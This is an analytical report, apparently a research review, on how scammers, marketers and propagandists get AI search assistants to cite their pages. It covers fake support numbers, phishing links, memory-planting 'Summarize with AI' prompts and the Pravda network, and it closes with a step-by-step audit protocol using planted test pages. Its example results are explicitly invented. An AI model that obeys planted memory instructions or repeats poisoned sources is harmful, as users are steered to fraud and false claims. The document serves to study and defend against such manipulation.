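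Google indexed almost all the pages within a week. The site lost most of its visibility after two updates to Google's search, but ChatGPT kept using it. Yesilyurt (2026), in *Publish stats, get cited*, counts more than 10,000 visits from ChatGPT in seven months and links from more than 330 other domains, including Shopify's and DHL's. The site's numbers also appeared in an academic paper and in a Qatari financial group's investment research.

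ChatGPT's page-fetching agent opened pages on the site about 72,000 times in 30 days, an average of about one fetch for each of the site's roughly 65,000 pages. If the 10,000 visits were spread evenly over the seven months, there were about 1,400 a month, or one for every fifty fetches. Neither number is a citation rate, because ChatGPT may fetch a page without using it in the answer, and users may not visit the pages it cites.

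Peec AI sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers, so it has an interest in showing that publishing statistics works. The test also had no comparison site that published genuine figures, or the same false figures on fewer pages. Other causes may have contributed to the result. Links from well-known companies, for example, could have led more writers to the site independently of ChatGPT.

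Still, the test shows a harm that most experiments miss because they end once the assistant has answered. When a company blog repeats an invented statistic, an assistant can later find the number on two websites that look independent, and deleting the original page would no longer remove the claim. The number of pages may also have mattered mainly because they covered many narrow questions. Few people publish figures on topics such as content marketing in a small country, so one page could be the only source available.

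### False support numbers

A fraudster may benefit as much from a phone number in an AI answer as from a link. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape (2025) described what it believed was the first real campaign to make assistants recommend false customer support numbers for airlines. The fraudsters placed the numbers on hacked government and university websites, on popular WordPress blogs, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. Dark Sourcery, a campaign that came to light in September 2026, also relied on false support numbers.

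In *Dial F for Fraud*, Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation, looked at searches for help with payment services such as Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. In the case it analysed, scammers had planted their phone number in PDF files, and a search engine's AI Overview presented it as a main contact alongside genuine advice. Some of the targets were trying to report an earlier fraud and were already upset and in a hurry.

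These cases are good evidence that the scammers' text caused the false answers, because a false support number works much like the markers in a live experiment. The genuine company never published the number, so an answer that contains it almost certainly drew on the scammers' text, directly or through a copy. The choice of host websites also fits the live experiments, in which being on a favoured website helped a post more than repetition did.

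The reports don't include a success rate, however. Nobody outside the campaigns knows how many files and comments the scammers planted, and the reports don't record how many questions produced the genuine phone number. Graphika argues that people are less likely to notice a scam number when it appears among legitimate advice. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a test with readers or records of calls.

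### Phishing pages and fake shops

Two companies have counted dangerous links in thousands of answers from AI assistants. Netcraft, which finds and removes phishing sites, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login and account pages of large banks and retailers. Podqi, which protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about shopping for 151 brands. Antipov (2026) reports Podqi's results in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, as does Landymore (2026) in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*.

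| | Netcraft | Podqi |
|---|---|---|
| Time of test | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | How to reach a brand's account or online services | Where to buy a brand, including from alternative sellers and regional websites |
| Answers | 2,905 | 6,795 |
| What counted | Live pages under an attacker's control | Shops posing as a brand, suspected sellers of counterfeits, and abandoned domains |
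| Share of answers with at least one | 1.7% | about 9% |
| Comparison with ordinary search | None reported | None reported |

Podqi's rate is about five times Netcraft's, but this doesn't mean that shopping is five times as dangerous as banking. Podqi used a wider definition, which included abandoned domains that a fraudster might take over later. It also included small brands and asked for alternative sellers, which invites an assistant to look beyond the official website.

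Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* also gives a rate per link, which is much lower. Of the 20,706 links in its answers, 0.28%, or about 58, were malicious. These appeared in 49 answers. The affected answers had slightly more than one malicious link on average, and an average answer had seven links in total, so the position of the malicious link matters a good deal. In one of Netcraft's examples, the first link Copilot offered was a page imitating the Wells Fargo login. In another, an assistant answered a question about the official website of Kohl's, an American department store, with a fake shop.

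Netcraft's data don't establish its claim that fraudsters are exploiting GEO. A phishing page copies a bank's name and wording to fool people, and the same text could bring the page up in a search even if its owner had never thought about assistants. Netcraft also cites Germain's hot-dog page, which had no competition, and the doubled manipulation rate that Chen and colleagues claimed, which their figures don't support. Comparing phishing pages that assistants cited with similar ones they didn't would give better evidence.

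The results also don't show a trend since 2025, when Netcraft found that 34% of the websites in assistants' answers didn't belong to the brand in question. Most of those were wrong or unclaimed addresses that a model without search had apparently made up. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes one exception, a live phishing page that Perplexity recommended. The 1.7% covers only live malicious pages, so the drop from 34% may be entirely due to the difference in what was counted.

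Podqi found risky sites in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, including answers that warned against the site. Overall, 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% advised against it. The assistants therefore recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers (57% of the 9% that included one).

ChatGPT warned the user in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. If Podqi collected the same number of answers from each assistant, ChatGPT gave most of the warnings, and the other two warned in only about 3% of their risky answers. Excluding answers with warnings lowers the share of ChatGPT's answers that contained a risky site from 8% to about 6%. Gemini still does better at 4%, so the order of the three stays the same, but a test that counted only links would have made ChatGPT look a little worse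 than it was.

The type of question mattered as much as the choice of assistant. Risky sites appeared in 16% of answers to questions about international shipping and regional websites. Sometimes the assistant invented a regional shop for a brand that had none, a model error that requires no manipulation. In another case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones.

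Between Podqi's two rounds in September, the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7%. The companies may have improved their filters, some of the sites may have gone offline, or the search results may have changed. Whatever the cause, a single round would have given a misleading figure.

Neither company knows how many people followed the links or lost money. TechSpot reports that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The copies took orders and payment details but delivered nothing.

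### Is AI search more dangerous than ordinary search?

A dangerous link in an AI answer adds to a person's risk only if they would otherwise have found a safer one. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison, which the newer counts lack, in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*. They collected malicious websites from databases of known threats and put related queries to seven AI search products. The products often returned malicious links, even when the query contained only harmless keywords. Entering a website's address directly produced risky answers more often, while asking in natural language reduced the risk slightly.

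Luo and colleagues found that the AI products were both more useful and safer than traditional search engines. This counters reports that present every bad link as a new danger created by assistants. The finding may not hold in 2026, because the products have changed and fraudsters have had more time to adapt to them. Users could also be less safe with an assistant even if a smaller share of its links is harmful, because a person who compares ten search results may notice a strange address that they would accept in a confidently worded answer.

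Luo and colleagues based their queries on websites already known to be malicious. This finds failures efficiently, since random questions would produce very few, but the resulting rates apply to people whose questions already bring them close to a malicious site. Netcraft and Podqi started from brands instead, so their figures are nearer to what a customer might see, although they also wrote their own questions.

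### Marketing through the assistant's memory

Unlike fraudsters, who try to hide, marketers often use their companies' own names. In *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers described one such practice, which uses the "Summarize with AI" buttons that many websites now display. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a request for a summary already filled in. Some of these requests also included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

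This differs from indirect prompt injection in a search result because the instruction reaches the model as if the user had written it. The company's page doesn't need to rank in any search. One click could, in principle, influence answers weeks later, in conversations that never cite the page with the button. Since ChatGPT sometimes adds facts from saved memories to its search queries, the instruction could affect which pages it retrieves as well as which it cites.

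Microsoft's count of attempts doesn't show how many readers clicked or how many later answers changed. The closest evidence comes from *Bad Memory*, in which recent models sometimes followed instructions planted in an agent's notes. But in that study the instructions were already in the notes, whereas a button first has to get its instruction saved. Almost every test described so far would also miss this practice, because researchers usually ask their questions from a fresh account with no memories.

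At least 31 companies used the practice in the traffic Microsoft examined, but this is not an estimate for the whole web. Microsoft could recognise the practice because the instructions were readable in the links. Paid articles and reviews leave no such trace, and a vendor may charge as little as the 14 dollars that Liu and colleagues paid.

### Lists that put their publisher first

A more familiar technique is for a company to publish a list of the best products in its market and rank itself first. Germain's hot-dog page was a list of this kind, written after a tip that people all over the internet were influencing assistants in the same way. The format suits assistants because a user who asks for the best lawn seed wants a ranking, and a page with that title already provides one.

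Even an accurate list can use criteria that favour the publisher's own lawn mix. If the page says who published it, the main risk is that the assistant will leave this out and write only that the mix "ranks first".

If ChatGPT recommends the mix and links to the list, it might have recommended the mix anyway and picked the list as a convenient source. To test whether such pages affect recommendations, the publisher could write comparisons for twenty of its products, publish ten chosen at random, and see whether assistants recommend those ten more often than the rest.

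### Propaganda and the Pravda network

The most prominent dispute over manipulated answers concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, an organisation that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. The sites attract few human readers, so researchers suspected that the articles were aimed at search engines and language models rather than people.

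NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025. It picked 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked each chatbot about each one in three ways: neutrally, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce disinformation might. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, and 56 linked to articles from the network. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding search results and training data to influence AI models.

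The links support only part of that conclusion. About 150 of the 450 answers repeated the claims, so even if every answer with a link was among them, more than 90 repeated a claim without linking to the network. The models could have picked up those claims from other websites, from training, or from the wording of the question. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, although this doesn't make its counts wrong.

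Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* In their tests of four chatbots, about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually describing them as unreliable or disputed. The references occurred mainly in answers to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. The researchers therefore attributed them to data voids, which can lead an assistant to cite the network for lack of better sources, even without a deliberate campaign to influence the models.

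Demos, a British think tank, reported a figure between those two in July 2026. It found that 16.6% of the answers it collected repeated or legitimised pro-Russian narratives from one sanctioned outlet. Demos had built its questions from the outlet's own articles. The figure also covers more than repetition, because an answer can legitimise a narrative by presenting it as one of several reasonable views.

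A fourth test suggests that assistants may handle such claims better than search engines do. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint project with NewsGuard, found in August that chatbots failed less often than search results. A chatbot failed if, for instance, it repeated a false narrative as true or accepted a false premise in the question. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page offered false information. The chatbots' lower failure rate is more notable because this standard is lenient: a search engine passes with one good link among several bad ones.

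NPR also found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as search engines linked to them. The two results are compatible because an assistant can find the same propaganda as a search engine but contradict it, or cite it as evidence of what a government claims. Counting links to state media would not have shown the difference.

### How the questions affect the results

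Much of the disagreement over rates comes from how each group chose its questions:

| Test | Starting point for the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims the network had spread, each asked in three ways | About 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Pro-Kremlin claims, including some with little other coverage | About 5% repeated disinformation; 8% referred to the network |
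| Demos, 2026 | Articles by one sanctioned outlet | 16.6% repeated or legitimised its narratives |
| NPR, 2026 | False narratives, put to both chatbots and search engines | Chatbots failed less often than search results |

All four started from material that propagandists had already published and asked questions relevant to it. A question built from an article is likely to share its names and framing, and so to bring up that article in a search. Guerra and colleagues' test pages also appeared somewhat more often when a question borrowed phrases from the pages. Demos's method is a reasonable way to study someone who has just read the outlet's story and asks an assistant about it, but it is much less informative about someone who asks in general terms how the war is going.

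The same feature makes it hard to use these rates to decide between flooding and data voids. Stories that only a sanctioned outlet reports have, almost by definition, little reliable coverage. An outlet that publishes a lot will also have more such stories. Demos's 16.6% is therefore about what one might expect under either explanation.

### What would separate flooding from data voids

The two explanations make different predictions if a researcher varies the number of planted articles separately from the amount of reliable coverage:

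| | Little reliable coverage | Much reliable coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One planted article | Flooding predicts few citations; data voids predict many | Both predict few |
| Hundreds of planted articles | Both predict many | Flooding predicts many; data voids predict few |

Only the top left and bottom right cells can distinguish between the explanations. Guerra and colleagues have already filled in the top left cell. They found that a single page on an established domain was often enough to appear in an answer.

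There is little evidence for the bottom right cell. Assistants rarely cited the posts by Liu and colleagues on an existing debate, but nine articles are too few to test the effect of a flood. Tang and colleagues found no clear benefit from more paid posts, though differences between the clients could have hidden one. So far the evidence favours data voids as the explanation for what assistants find through search. It doesn't rule out an effect from millions of articles, because no researcher could responsibly publish that many to test it.

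Existing propaganda could provide a better test. For each of several hundred of the network's claims, a researcher could count how many articles the network published and how many reliable outlets covered the claim. The researcher would then ask assistants equally neutral questions about every claim and see which count better predicts whether they repeat it. Asking again after fact-checkers publish a rebuttal would also help. If the false answers mostly disappear while the network's articles stay online, a shortage of reliable material was probably the main cause.

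Flooding could also work through training, which has to be tested separately, with search turned off. If a model without search repeats a claim that appeared only on the network's sites, it must have learned the claim from them or from copies. Checking only cited links can't detect this. Publishing more articles that are reliable might correct today's search results without changing what an older model has learned.

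Both explanations may be partly right. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will cover thousands of small events that no reliable outlet reports, just as Yesilyurt's 50,000 pages covered thousands of statistics that nobody else had published. Flooding is then an easy way to become the only source in many data voids at once. The two explanations still call for different remedies. If volume is the problem, an assistant's operator can block the network's domains or give them less weight. If the problem is a lack of good sources, another publisher can fill the same gap after one network is blocked, so the assistant has to recognise when it has too little reliable information to answer.

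### From cases to frequency

The support numbers prove that scammers' text has reached AI answers, and the hot-dog page proves that one person could change what several major assistants told others. These cases don't establish how often such things happen, which depends on what people ask.

Suppose assistants handle every question that resembles one of the sanctioned outlet's articles as they did in Demos's test, and never repeat its narratives otherwise. If one in 500 questions about the war resembles such an article, the narratives appear in

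0.002 × 0.166 = 0.00033,

or about one answer in 3,000. If it is one in 20, they appear in about one answer in 120. Demos's result is the same in both situations, yet the second involves 25 times as many misleading answers.

Counting reported cases can't fill this gap, because cases are reported unevenly. A journalist whose hoax fails has no story, so published hoaxes make success look more common than it is. Reports of fraud probably miss most cases, since successful fraudsters have reason to keep quiet. These errors don't cancel out predictably. A sound estimate would need a random sample of real users' questions and the answers they received, with a check of every source behind those answers. Only the companies that run the assistants have such records.

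## How much citations vary by chance and how large a test must be

Without access to the companies' records, a tester has to estimate from a sample of answers how often an assistant cites manipulated pages. A second sample would give a different figure even if nothing on the web had changed. A tester who ignores this can easily mistake chance variation for a successful attack or a working defence.

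### Why the same question brings different sources

Martinez notes that chance affects every step, from deciding whether to search to writing the answer. ChatGPT's search queries differ from run to run, so it may have different pages to choose from. The search index changes as crawlers add and drop pages. The model also picks its words partly at random, so the same passages can lead to different links. Over longer periods, the company may replace the model or the search system.

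Developers can make a model choose the most likely word every time by setting its "temperature" to zero, but its answers can still vary. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked AI search systems questions that allowed only a yes, a no or a mixed answer, then repeated them five minutes later. At temperature zero, the answer changed for 9% of the questions with GPT-4o and 27% with Perplexity's Sonar.

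In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) repeated questions to three assistants every ten minutes and checked whether the cited pages had changed in the meantime. The pages mostly hadn't changed, so the variation in citations came from the assistants.

### From one minute to two months

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 questions in German to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode on about 45 days between January and March 2026. The questions came from common searches in Switzerland, on subjects such as running shoes and phone contracts. For each pair of consecutive days, they calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of sources cited on both days divided by the number cited on at least one. The average ranged from 0.34 for consumer electronics to 0.42 for telecommunications.

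They overstate the change when they interpret an overlap of 0.35 as meaning that about 65% of the sources change overnight. At that overlap, about half of each list stays the same. For example, two lists of ten that share five sources contain fifteen different sources in total, so their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

The researchers also asked each question up to ten times and compared only answers collected within 24 hours of each other. The overlap was 0.32 to 0.43, almost the same as between days. Most of the daily change is therefore chance, and a tester learns very little from seeing a page disappear from an answer overnight. Gemini was the most consistent, with an average overlap of 0.51, and ChatGPT the least, with 0.23. Overlap varied even more between questions, from below 0.2 to above 0.8.

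Over months, the cited sources also change for reasons other than chance. Kirsten and colleagues repeated thousands of searches after about two months in 2025. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran each of 100 searches twice at the same moment, which shows how much change to expect from chance alone.

| Time between runs | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results | Measured by |
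|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.78 | Grossman and colleagues |
| About two months | 0.18 | 0.45 | Kirsten and colleagues |

The two groups used different questions, so the comparison between rows is approximate, but a fall from 0.66 to 0.18 is much too large to be due to chance. It is also consistent with the drift that Chen and Koudas found in ChatGPT and Gemini over ten weeks. A tester who compares July's answers with September's could easily mistake changes that would have happened anyway for the effect of an attack.

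Small changes in wording can also change which sources are cited, even when the meaning stays the same. Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or removing a question mark. For AI Overviews, a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top of the list was 0.69 between identical queries and 0.49 between the original and edited ones, a fall of 29%. The fall was 14% for ordinary results and 4% for Gemini. Some of the difference may come from the choice of questions, because the identical queries were a separate sample of 100. Switching between a phone and a desktop computer also changed the sources in AI Overviews more than moving the search from New Jersey to Texas did.

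Long research reports may vary most of all. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of one prompt, in which the median overlap in cited pages between pairs of reports was just over 0.01. A tester who ran the prompt once would have seen almost none of the pages that the other nine reports cited, although a single prompt can't show what is typical.

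A citation rate can be meaningful even when overlap is low. An assistant could cite a test page in 15% of its answers month after month, while nobody could predict which answers. But when overlap is low, one answer is weak evidence of the rate.

### Answers without citations

In the same-day runs by Schulte and colleagues, 57.8% of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, which they attribute to ChatGPT not searching the web for those questions. They excluded these answers when calculating overlap. That is reasonable for comparing lists of sources, but excluding them would be a serious mistake when calculating how often an assistant cites a manipulated page.

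Suppose ChatGPT gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 cite such a page and 578 cite nothing. The citation rate is

50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%.

If the tester discards the answers without citations, it becomes

50 ÷ 422 = 11.8%.

Another assistant that also cites the page 50 times in 1,000 answers, but cites at least one source in every answer, would have a rate of 5% whether or not answers without sources are excluded. Users of both assistants see the page equally often, but excluding those answers makes ChatGPT look more than twice as vulnerable. The 11.8% measures only how often the page appears in answers that cite sources, so a tester can report it alongside the 5% but not in place of it.

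The size of this distortion depends on the questions. In the March survey for *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 98.3% of ChatGPT's answers had citations, compared with 42.2% in the Swiss test. Many of the survey's questions, such as those about recent events, were more likely to need a search. By contrast, when Kirsten and colleagues asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search never searched.

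An answer without citations is also different from a missing answer. Gemini returned results on only 22 to 26 of the roughly 45 days in the Swiss test. A page may fail to load, a company may block an account that sends too many questions, or the tester's software may overlook the links. The tester can't learn from these failures whether the assistant would have cited the page. If 100 of 1,000 attempts fail and 50 of the other 900 answers cite the page, the count for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 50 to 150, or 5% to 15%, which is too wide a range to tell a safe result from a worrying one.

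### How many answers a comparison needs

Even a large sample can leave a ranking uncertain. Sielinski, who works for the GEO firm IQRush, asked OpenAI's search product 200 questions about running gear. Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World about 6.0%, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 5.5% to 12.5% and 4.0% to 8.0%. Sielinski concludes from the overlap that Tom's Guide's lead could be noise. That may be right, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so a better check is to calculate one interval for the difference itself.

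It is cheaper to work out the necessary sample before the test. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new technique raises the citation rate from 5% to 15%. One group of answers comes from questions about ordinary test pages, and the other from questions about pages that use the technique. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a real difference of this size will turn out statistically significant. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, each group needs about

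7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

= 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01 = 137 answers,

or about 140 to be safe. The 7.85 follows from the choice of 80% power and the conventional 5% significance level. Smaller effects need far more answers. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 per group.

### Why repeated answers count for less

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, meaning that knowing one wouldn't help predict another, but in most live tests they aren't. Guerra and colleagues, for example, found some pages cited in nearly all nine answers on their subject and others in none. After seeing three answers on a subject, a tester learns less from six more on that subject than from six on new subjects.

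The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike the answers on one topic are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers on different topics, and 1 if they always agree. With *m* answers per topic, the tester has to multiply the number of answers by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

In Guerra and colleagues' regression, the correlation between answers on the same topic was 0.366. With nine answers per topic, this multiplies the number of answers needed by 1 + 8 × 0.366 = 3.93. Each group then needs about 140 × 3.93 = 550 answers, or about 61 topics. Guerra and colleagues had 56 topics in total, which is one reason they couldn't rule out modest effects.

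The tester can choose how to divide the work between topics and repeats:

| Answers per topic | Topics per group | Answers per group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 81 | 242 |
| 9 | 61 | 550 |
| 30 | 54 | 1,626 |

Going from nine answers per topic to thirty triples the number of answers but reduces the number of topics needed by only seven. No amount of repetition would bring the number of topics below 51 (140 × 0.366). Repeats are still worthwhile if each new topic requires somebody to write and publish a page, since asking another question takes very little work.

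These figures are rough because the 0.366 describes log odds rather than yes-or-no results. It is the variance between topics, 1.899, divided by the sum of that variance and 3.29, the chance variation that a logistic regression assumes. For yes-or-no results at a rate near 10%, the same differences between topics would give a correlation of only about 0.16, and about 36 topics per group would be enough. But the 0.366 also leaves out differences that the regression already explained, such as the type of website. A test that mixes websites without accounting for them would have more variation between topics and need a larger sample. Sixty topics is a sensible starting point until a pilot test gives a better estimate.

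Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question to measure how often an assistant names a brand, and eight to measure which sources it cites. In their data, this many runs brought the standard error below 0.10, but for a brand that appears in half of all answers, seven independent runs give 0.19. Martinez gives better advice, which is to keep repeating the question until the confidence interval is narrow enough. The tester has to choose the width in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the result looks significant will find effects that don't exist.

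### Treating topics as the unit

The analysis has to allow for the same problem. A simple way is to calculate one citation rate for each topic and then work only with those rates:

standard error = standard deviation of the topic rates ÷ √(number of topics)

The replication in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* found a citation rate of 32.4%, with a published 95% interval of 30.4% to 34.4%. That interval treats all 2,100 answers as independent, but the rates for the ten topics ranged from 0% to 58%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Calculating the standard error from the variation between topics gives 16 ÷ √10, or about 5 points, which widens the 95% interval to roughly 21% to 44%. The posts clearly reached the assistants, but the experiment measured the citation rate much less precisely than the published interval suggests.

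When the calculation is more complicated than an average, a tester can use a clustered bootstrap. Thousands of times, a program draws whole topics at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a comparison of the sources that different assistants cite, uses this method and keeps all the data for a question together.

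### When an assistant never cites the page

A result of zero needs the same care. Each assistant in that replication was due to answer 210 times, with three questions a day for a week on each of ten topics. Suppose an assistant never cites a test post, as happened with DeepSeek. Its true rate could still be above zero. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which a run of *n* zeros would still occur 5% of the time:

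upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 210 answers are independent, the limit is 1.4%. If the 21 answers on each topic always agree, the test has only ten independent results, and the limit rises to 26%. If the correlation between answers on the same topic is 0.366, the 210 answers are equivalent to about 25 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 11%. The data can't show which limit is right, because the results were all zero and so give no information about how much topics differ.

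Even the 26% applies only to posts on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, the three websites in the test. If an assistant's search doesn't cover those sites, testing a hundred more topics would still produce no citations of those posts.

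## How to test a deployed assistant, step by step

Suppose a consumer organisation wants to know whether a marketing firm could get an assistant to cite made-up gardening advice. Simply publishing a few false pages and asking the assistant about them would produce results that are hard to interpret. If the assistant never cited a page, its search might have missed the page or its model might have rejected it. If it cited a page on a subject nobody else covers, the organisation would still know little about how it answers questions on a well-covered subject such as lawn care. The eight steps below address these problems, mostly through decisions made before any page is published.

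### Step 1: describe the manipulator

Testers have to specify what kind of publisher they are simulating, because an assistant that ignores a stranger's new blog may still cite a post from an old account with a long history. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu and colleagues distinguish publishers who register accounts by hand and post normally from those who use commercial tools to build up account histories, coordinate posts and fake engagement. The researchers posted only as the first kind, so their citation rates don't cover the second.

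The description should also include the budget and the amount of feedback because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a method's score depends on both. A firm that can question the assistant a thousand times and revise its page after each answer is a stronger opponent than one that publishes once.

The organisation in the example assumes a small firm with ordinary accounts on one gardening website that anyone can join. The firm spends $10 per page, including labour, and never revises a page after seeing the assistant's answers.

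### Step 2: decide what to estimate

A test can estimate three different quantities:

- The effect once retrieved is how much a change to a page raises its chance of citation when the search has already returned it. An auditor can measure this by inserting pages into search results.
- The effect through the whole system includes the search, so the auditor has to put pages on the live web.
- The frequency in real use depends on what people ask, and only the company's records can show it.

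The organisation chooses to measure the effect through the whole system. It wants to know how often the assistant cites a new false page, and whether it cites the page more often when the page claims support from an independent test that never took place. It writes down both questions, and how it will calculate the answers, before it collects any data.

### Step 3: choose harmless subjects with different amounts of coverage

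The organisation picks 120 subjects: 40 invented ones, such as a lawn tool that doesn't exist; 40 contested ones, such as whether to leave grass clippings on the lawn; and 40 well-covered ones, such as how often to mow. It mixes them because testing only invented subjects would exaggerate the danger for most questions, and testing only well-covered ones might miss it.

The false claims must be harmless even if somebody believes them. For the page on mowing, the organisation makes up a name for a mowing pattern and credits the pattern to a fictional gardener. It also writes three questions about each subject before writing the pages, so that it can't copy the pages' wording into the questions.

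### Step 4: check that the claims are new

The organisation checks whether the assistant already knows any of the markers, because finding a known marker in an answer would prove nothing. It asks the assistant about every subject more than once, since answers vary, with search on and, where possible, off. It also looks for the markers on the web. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 answer each test question four times without tools and dropped the questions it got right at least twice. For an auditor, even one appearance of a marker is a reason to replace it.

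Some answers will be ambiguous, so the organisation follows the procedure Liu and colleagues used. Two people label each answer separately, and if they can't agree, the organisation treats the subject as already known. On contested and well-covered subjects, only the markers need to be new. The organisation keeps all these early answers so it can later see which sources the new pages displace.

### Step 5: assign the pages at random

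The organisation sorts the subjects into 60 pairs with similar coverage and similar questions. In each pair, it tosses a coin to choose which subject gets a test page containing the fake independent test. The other subject gets a control page that states its false claim plainly. Both pages carry markers and go up on the same website on the same day.

Without the coin toss, the tester might give the more promising subjects to the technique they expect to work. Guerra and colleagues, for example, decided how many pages to put on each kind of website but don't describe assigning them at random. Without the control pages, the organisation could only compare answers before and after publication, and Martinez warns that this comparison can't separate a page's effect from ordinary variation in the assistant's answers. The two versions also need different subjects, because otherwise they would compete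 for a place in the same answer.

With nine answers per subject, 60 subjects in each group are just about enough to detect an overall rise in the citation rate from 5% to 15%, but not enough to detect that rise at each level of coverage.

### Step 6: question the product that people use

Collecting answers through a developer interface is easier than through a website, but the two may behave differently. Guerra and colleagues compared them under equivalent settings and found a match for Gemini and Perplexity but not for ChatGPT. They therefore questioned ChatGPT through its website, which was slower. ChatGPT temporarily restricted their two new accounts, and they had to cut back to batches of 40 questions, with an hour between batches.

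They also turned off ChatGPT's memory, so that one answer couldn't influence the next, and opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations. The organisation follows the same routine and notes the date, model version, language and location. But many real users have memory turned on, so the results apply to somebody asking for the first time.

### Step 7: record each outcome separately

For every answer, the organisation records:

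- whether the assistant searched, and with which queries;
- whether the search returned the page;
- whether the answer cited the page;
- whether the answer repeated a marker;
- whether the answer warned the reader;
- which other sources the answer cited.

The first two are often invisible from outside, so the organisation marks them as unknown instead of guessing. A single combined score would hide the cause of a failure, which matters because a better model wouldn't help if the search never returned the page.

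A citation doesn't prove that the assistant used the page in its answer. Martinez describes an audit of four early assistants in which only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The best proof would be to generate the answer with and without the page and compare the two, but outside testers can't remove a page from the context, so they have to rely on markers instead.

To find displaced sources, the organisation compares the links in each answer with those from before publication. It does this for both groups because many links would have changed anyway.

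### Step 8: repeat, delete and keep measuring

Assistants pick up new posts at different speeds, so the organisation asks its three questions on days 7, 14 and 28, which gives nine answers per subject. It deletes the pages on day 29. Because assistants may keep citing deleted pages, it then repeats the questions every week until two rounds in a row contain no citation and no marker.

### Results and a verdict

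Suppose the assistant answers all 1,080 questions, with these invented results:

| Prior coverage | Page | Answers | Cited the page | Repeated a marker | Repeated a marker without a warning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Control | 180 | 54 (30%) | 47 | 40 |
| None | Test | 180 | 72 (40%) | 63 | 52 |
| Contested | Control | 180 | 9 (5%) | 4 | 3 |
| Contested | Test | 180 | 18 (10%) | 7 | 5 |
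| Well covered | Control | 180 | 2 (1.1%) | 0 | 0 |
| Well covered | Test | 180 | 5 (2.8%) | 1 | 1 |

Overall, the assistant cited the test pages in 95 of 540 answers (17.6%) and the control pages in 65 (12.0%), a difference of 5.6 percentage points. The test pages did better at every level, but the uncertainty should be calculated from pairs of subjects rather than individual answers. If the differences between the paired subjects have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error is 35 ÷ √60, or 4.5 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −3 to 14 points, so the fake independent test may help a good deal or not at all.

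The differences between levels of coverage are much larger, but the organisation couldn't assign coverage at random, and invented subjects differ from popular ones in other ways, including how the questions name them.

The cost per successful citation depends on what counts as a success. The firm would have paid $200 for the 20 test pages at each level, including the failures. If each citing answer counts as a success, that comes to $2.78 per success for invented subjects, $11.11 for contested ones and $40 for well-covered ones. If the organisation had asked twice as many questions, these figures would have fallen by about half, even though the firm's pages would have been no more successful.

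A manipulator cares about the answers that real users see:

cost per citing answer = cost of the page ÷ (citation rate × number of times people ask)

With invented numbers for how often people ask about each subject in a month, the order reverses:

| Prior coverage | Citation rate | Questions a month | Citing answers a month | Cost per citing answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40% | 5 | 2 | $5.00 |
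| Contested | 10% | 200 | 20 | $0.50 |
| Well covered | 2.8% | 5,000 | 139 | $0.07 |

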